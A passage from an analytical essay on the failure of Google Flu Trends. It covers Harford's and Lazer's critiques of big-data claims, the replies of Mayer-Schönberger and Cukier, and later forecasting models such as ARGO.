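Other researchers found the same with different methods. Lampos and colleagues rebuilt Google's model and found that its estimates for 2008–2013 were off by an average of 20.4% of the CDC's figure. For 2009–2013, estimates from two-week-old CDC data alone were off by 14.3%, and estimates combining those data with the rebuilt model were off by 10.2%. Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, found that adding Google's estimates to forecasts based on past flu levels reduced the forecasts' error by 16% to 53%. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, calculated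 that a correction based on recent CDC data would have reduced the squared error for 2012–13 by 80%.

### The revisions and the end of the service

Google announced a revised US model in October 2013 and applied it to estimates from 1 August. Its accounts of the revision are not fully consistent. Copeland and colleagues described two improvements: damping the effect of media coverage and using elastic net. A year later, Stefansen wrote that the 2013–14 model was a retrained one "still using the original method", which, if accurate, means it did not use elastic net.

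Lazer and colleagues evaluated the new model in March 2014. It was too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and its estimate of the season's peak was about 30% above the CDC's. Its mean absolute error was 0.211, slightly lower than the lagged CDC model's 0.233, but a difference that small could easily be chance. A model that combined both sources had an error of 0.085. With so few weeks of data, that improvement was not statistically significant at the national level, but it was when they compared the models across regions.

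"Still appears sick" is a harsh title for these results, since Google had plainly reduced the overestimates. The authors worried that it might have done so just by lowering the estimates in general, without better understanding how searches relate to flu. A model that gives searches less weight when the news is covering flu heavily could also underestimate flu in a season when the coverage is heavy and the illness is severe.

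They had trouble finding out more. A file on Google's site presented as the 2009 model's estimates for earlier years actually contained the 2008 model's. They could confirm this only from an old copy of the site in the Internet Archive. For 6 October 2013, Google's main data page gave 1.405%, while another file, supposedly from the same new model, gave 0.328%. They tried to contact Google about this but could not reach it.

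On 31 October 2014, Google announced a model for the 2014–15 season that would take in CDC data as the season went on. The New York Times' *The New Thing in Google Flu Trends Is Traditional Data* (2014) noted that this followed criticism of the repeated overestimates. The change was also close to what Lazer and colleagues had recommended in March.

The new model ran publicly for one season. On 20 August 2015, Google announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* that it would no longer maintain the Flu Trends website. It would instead supply the search data to specialists, including the CDC's influenza division, Columbia University's school of public health, Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard, so that they could build their own models. Anyone could still download the past estimates.

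## What the failure meant for the book's argument

Two weeks after Lazer and colleagues published their diagnosis, the economist and columnist Tim Harford used the flu case to attack the wider argument for big data. *Big Data: Are we making a big mistake?* (2014), his essay for the *Financial Times* magazine, is mainly about "found data", the records that searches, card payments and mobile phones leave behind. His objections apply to all three of the book's shifts, but more strongly to some than to others.

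### N = all

Mayer-Schönberger told Harford that his favoured definition of a big dataset is one where N = all, meaning that the data cover the entire population and nobody has to sample. Harford accepted that this removes sampling bias when it is true, as when election officials count every vote, but thought it was rarely true of found data. One example was Street Bump, an app that used the motion sensors in Boston drivers' phones to find potholes. It could record every bump from every phone running it and still over-represent young, affluent areas, where more people owned smartphones. Cathy O'Neil had made the same objection to the *Foreign Affairs* essay a year earlier in *the rise of big data big brother*, a 2013 post on the blog mathbabe. O'Neil wrote that "It's never all" and that the missing part is usually what people should care about most.

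Google's record of all searches was likewise not a record of all patients. This is a good objection to the phrase "N = all", but it doesn't explain the failure. If half the people who catch flu never searched for it, and that share stayed constant, fitting the formula to the CDC's figures would correct for the gap by raising the intercept. Google's model matched the CDC's figures very well in 2007–08 with data that were just as incomplete.

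The best reply to Harford and O'Neil is that a prediction needs a steady relation between the data and the target, but not complete coverage. This defends using searches to predict flu, but not the book's use of Google Flu Trends to show that complete data matters. If the system worked in its good years without complete data on flu, its success is not evidence for completeness.

The statistician Andrew Gelman raised a different problem in a comment on the blog post *big data needs big model* (2014). Someone may have all the data for 2013, he wrote, and still want to predict what people will do in 2014. Google had an enormous number of searches but had fitted its original model to only four flu seasons, and more searches from those seasons would not have increased the number of seasons.

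The book's main practical argument for complete data is that they should help with small areas and groups, but Google Flu Trends did poorly in small areas. Kandula and Shaman found that its errors were much larger for individual states than for the regions containing them, and tended to be larger in states with fewer than six million people. As a possible reason, they noted that a related Google service reports the volume of rare searches as zero. If Google Flu Trends used similar data, it had fewer usable queries in small states.

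### Messy data

In their vineyard example, Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier accept messy data on the condition that the errors are not all in the same direction. Harford illustrates what happens when they are with a 1936 opinion poll by *The Literary Digest*, an American magazine. The magazine set out to reach 10 million people and got 2.4 million replies, from which it forecast that Alfred Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt by 55% to 41%. Roosevelt won by 61% to 37%. George Gallup, who reportedly interviewed about 3,000 people, came much closer.

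A random sample of the same size would have had a margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points, but the magazine's forecast for Landon was 18 points too high. The magazine had taken addresses from car registrations and telephone directories, which over-represented prosperous people, and Landon's supporters were also more likely to reply. Collecting more replies from the same lists would not have corrected these biases.

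Google's flu estimates had errors of this kind, since they were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. But a forecaster can measure and subtract an error that is usually in the same direction. Kandula and Shaman did this with a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They gave it Google's latest estimate along with the previous three weeks of Google's and the CDC's figures. The correction cut the squared error by 44% overall.

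They also used the CDC's figures as first published, before late reports came in, so officials could have made a similar correction at the time. The corrected estimates were closer to the CDC's final figures than the CDC's first releases, which came out about six days later. This is probably the best evidence that messy search data were worth having.

The correction works only because someone keeps collecting clean data from doctors, using a fixed definition of illness. The book's second shift, toward accepting messy data, is still good advice if it means adding messy data to clean data, but poor advice if it means caring less about clean data.

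### Correlation without causes

Harford's main argument was that a theory-free analysis of correlations is "inevitably fragile", because someone who has no idea what produces a correlation cannot know what might break it. In his view, Google's engineers could not know what linked the search terms to flu.

Google's engineers had foreseen that worried healthy people might search too, and had built a check for news spikes. Knowing one way the correlation could break was not enough to prevent the model's failure, because the surge of 2012–13 lasted longer than the check was designed to handle.

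A forecaster can also detect a broken correlation without understanding why it broke, by comparing each estimate with the official figure when it arrives, and then refit the model. But the first bad estimates go out before anyone can correct them. That delay matters in the first weeks of a pandemic, though it may not matter much in an ordinary winter.

Harford wrote that giving causes less weight is fine for predictions in a stable environment, but not if the world is changing or if people hope to change it. This is compatible with the book's modest claim that knowing what without knowing why is often good enough, but not with its sweeping claim that the search for causal mechanisms is an illusion. Google's engineers needed to know the cause of the errors to choose a repair. Damping the effect of news coverage makes sense if news coverage was the problem, but does nothing about searches that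 Google's own suggestions had generated.

### How the authors and The Economist replied

Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger gave their first answer in the *Foreign Affairs* essay, before most of this criticism appeared. After their concession about December 2012, they added that "predictions are only probabilities" and are not always correct. They wrote that big data could still hint at the general direction of a development, and that Google's system "did just that".

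The remark about probabilities doesn't fit the errors. Good probabilistic forecasts are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but Google's were nearly always too high. Lazer and colleagues did not publish the count showing this until the following year.

The claim about direction is partly right. It fails at the peak of the 2012–13 season, when Google's figure kept rising after the CDC's had started to fall, but it holds up better over a longer period. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) measured how closely week-to-week changes in several estimates followed changes in the CDC's figures from 2009 to 2015. The correlation was 0.71 for Google Flu Trends and 0.44 for a rule that just repeated the previous week's CDC figure. Even in the 2012–13 season, the correlation was 0.50 for Google and 0.13 for the rule.

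*The Economist*, where Cukier was data editor, discussed the criticism in April 2014 in *The backlash against big data*. It agreed that data contain biases, that knowledge of the subject still matters and that bigger datasets produce more accidental correlations, but said these were problems of data analysis in general. It also said that Google had overestimated flu "four years running", but the run of high estimates reported in *Science* lasted about two years, and Google's original model had been too low in the summer of 2009.

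Brookings' *TechTank Response to Problems with Big Data* (2014) used the same defence against two other critics, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, arguing that they had blamed big data for problems of statistics in general.

The defence is correct, but it supports big data more than it supports the book's argument. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier argued that large datasets would let people worry less about sampling, exactness and causes. If the old problems are still there, the change is smaller than they said. The statistician David Spiegelhalter told Harford that small-data problems don't disappear in large datasets but "get worse." This is plainly true of accidental correlations, since a search through 50 million queries will turn up more of them than a search through 50.

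### Lazer's wider lesson

Lazer and colleagues ended their *Science* paper by suggesting that people talk less about a "big data revolution" and more about an "all data revolution", which would combine traditional and new sources. They argued that searches could do little to improve national estimates, because a simple forecast from old CDC reports already does so well. They saw more value in very local estimates, which the CDC cannot practically produce on a wide scale. The book had said something similar about cities, but it described as already achieved what Lazer and colleagues presented as a possibility.

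When other researchers defended work on Twitter data, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues agreed in *Twitter: Big Data Opportunities—Response* (2014) that the problems of Google Flu Trends were not inherent to the field.

In *Mistaken Analysis*, Lazer (2014) compared the episode with the 1948 US presidential election, when opinion polls wrongly predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman. The *New York Times* concluded that polling could not capture the nuances of human character. Humbled polling companies then developed better methods, and in 2012 the polls taken together predicted the national margin to within tenths of a percentage point and the winner in all 50 states. Lazer thought big data needed similar soul-searching, more open data and methods, and teams that included social scientists.

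The comparison is encouraging, but the pollsters could fix their own methods, whereas the people most eager to fix Google's model worked elsewhere and could not see the search queries it used.

### What later models achieved

Yang, Santillana and Kou built the best-known repair from public data. Their model, ARGO (AutoRegression with GOogle search data), has roughly this form:

flu(t) = a + Σ bⱼ·flu(t−j) + Σ cᵢ·xᵢ(t)

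The first sum covers the CDC's figures for earlier weeks, going back far enough to capture seasonal patterns. The second covers individual search terms, where xᵢ(t) is the search frequency of term i this week and cᵢ is its weight. Unlike Google's original model, ARGO refits its weights every week, using only the previous two years of data. It also penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero, so an average of 14 of the 100 candidate terms remained each week.

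The table shows each method's mean absolute error divided by the mean absolute error of repeating the previous week's CDC figure. A value below 1 means the method was more accurate than repeating that figure.

| Method | March 2009–July 2015 | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Google Flu Trends | 1.83 | 3.28 | 5.03 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
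| Last three CDC figures | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Last three CDC figures and Google Flu Trends | 0.89 | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.84 |

ARGO's errors were 35% smaller than the rule's over the whole period. Google's estimates were more accurate than the rule's in the last two seasons, so the service was recovering when Google closed it, much as Harford had expected. Adding those estimates to recent CDC figures improved accuracy in some seasons and reduced it in others. Yang and colleagues explained that a model given only a single combined number cannot reduce the weight of the particular queries that have gone wrong.

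ARGO's estimates were made in hindsight, though they used only CDC reports that would have been available each week. The model still missed the 2012–13 peak by a week, and it underestimated flu at the start of the 2009 pandemic before correcting itself a week later. Its developers also acknowledged that changes to Google's search engine would make its estimates less accurate until it adjusted.

ARGO did better than Google Flu Trends without a theory of why people search, which supports relying on correlation. But it did so with public search data that its authors called low-quality, and it discarded most of the search terms, which counts against the idea that more data can make up for poor data.

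*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) later tested the benchmark in that table as a forecasting method in its own right. The rule predicts that this week's percentage will equal the latest one from the CDC. From March 2007 to August 2015, its mean absolute error was 0.20 percentage points, against 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. With the CDC's figures as first published, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42. The rule also had the smaller error in most weeks in each of the ten regions the CDC then used.

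A forecast based on one number had been more accurate than one based on billions of searches, although the timing favored it slightly. The calculation assumes the simpler forecast is made on Friday, when the CDC releases the previous week's figure and the current week is nearly over, whereas Google updated its estimate every day.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues thought the rule won because it is simple and ignores everything except the most recent figure. The economist Jennifer Castle argued instead, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2021), that it won because it adapts. When the average level of a series shifts, a fixed model keeps missing by about the size of the shift, while the rule misses once and then starts from the new level. Complex models can also adapt, and the rule does badly when an epidemic is growing exponentially. If flu doubled every week, the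 rule would always predict half the true figure. ARGO's results support Castle, since ARGO also adapts and beat the rule in every season.

Castle also denied that big data models must overfit. If there are 10,000 candidate variables and each irrelevant one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing a test, only one irrelevant variable should get through on average. This deals with chance matches, but "high school basketball" would pass even a very strict test because searches for it really do rise every winter.

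Later work has focused on smaller areas and chosen search terms more carefully. In *Use Internet search data to accurately track state level influenza epidemics* (Yang, Ning and Kou, 2021), a version of ARGO that combines national, regional and state data reduced errors for individual states by an average of 28% compared with other methods.

In *Learning from pandemics*, Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) looked at which searches to trust. They grouped 42 flu-related terms by how their popularity rose and fell during the 2009 pandemic, when both illness and anxiety were high. One group of nine terms, including "flu symptoms" and "flu treatment", followed confirmed cases most closely, while another group followed news coverage. They used the nine terms to estimate cases in later flu seasons, up to 2019, and accounted for 90% to 97% of the variation. Random sets of nine terms from the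 same list averaged 56% to 81%, depending on the season.

This gives Harford some support, because separating the searches of sick people from those of worried people improved the estimates. But Mesquita and colleagues found the groups statistically and interpreted them afterwards, and they wrote that nobody would necessarily have predicted them. Choosing terms purely by their correlation with cases sometimes worked even better, but it was unstable, and the best number of terms ranged from 34 in one season to one in others. Their flu models used only searches, so the results don't show how much searches add to recent official figures.

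The gains were smaller for COVID-19. Searches for "loss of smell" lost much of their predictive value after early 2022, around the time the Omicron variant took over. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) reports that adding search data to a neural network improved forecasts slightly while hospital admissions were rising, but made them worse at the peaks and during declines.

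### "Framers"

Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger returned to data and decisions in *Framers* (2021), written with Francis de Véricourt, a professor of management science. The book is about the mental models, or frames, that people use to reason about cause and effect and to imagine how things could be otherwise. In its description of the book, the Oxford Internet Institute writes that people always hear that "more data is better", but that "this is backwards". On this view, humans decide well because they can imagine possibilities that no data yet contain.

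The blurb for a 2022 edition of Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier's later book, *Make Better Decisions In The Age of Big Data*, promises that they "now show the limits of data", which sounds like a retraction. Mayer-Schönberger described the connection differently in a 2022 interview with the investment firm Baillie Gifford. He said the later book grew out of something they noticed while writing *Big Data*, that people could make different decisions from the same sound data. "Whatever the data, it's feeding into mental models," he said.

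Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger had already asked for room for intuition and common sense at the end of their 2013 essay, where they described big data as a tool "meant to inform, rather than explain". Still, the emphasis of *Framers* is far from that of *Big Data*, which called the ideal of finding causal mechanisms an illusion. The dispute over Google's overestimates depends on the kind of question *Framers* is about: how many people would have searched for flu that winter if there had been less news coverage, or if Google had not suggested it to them.
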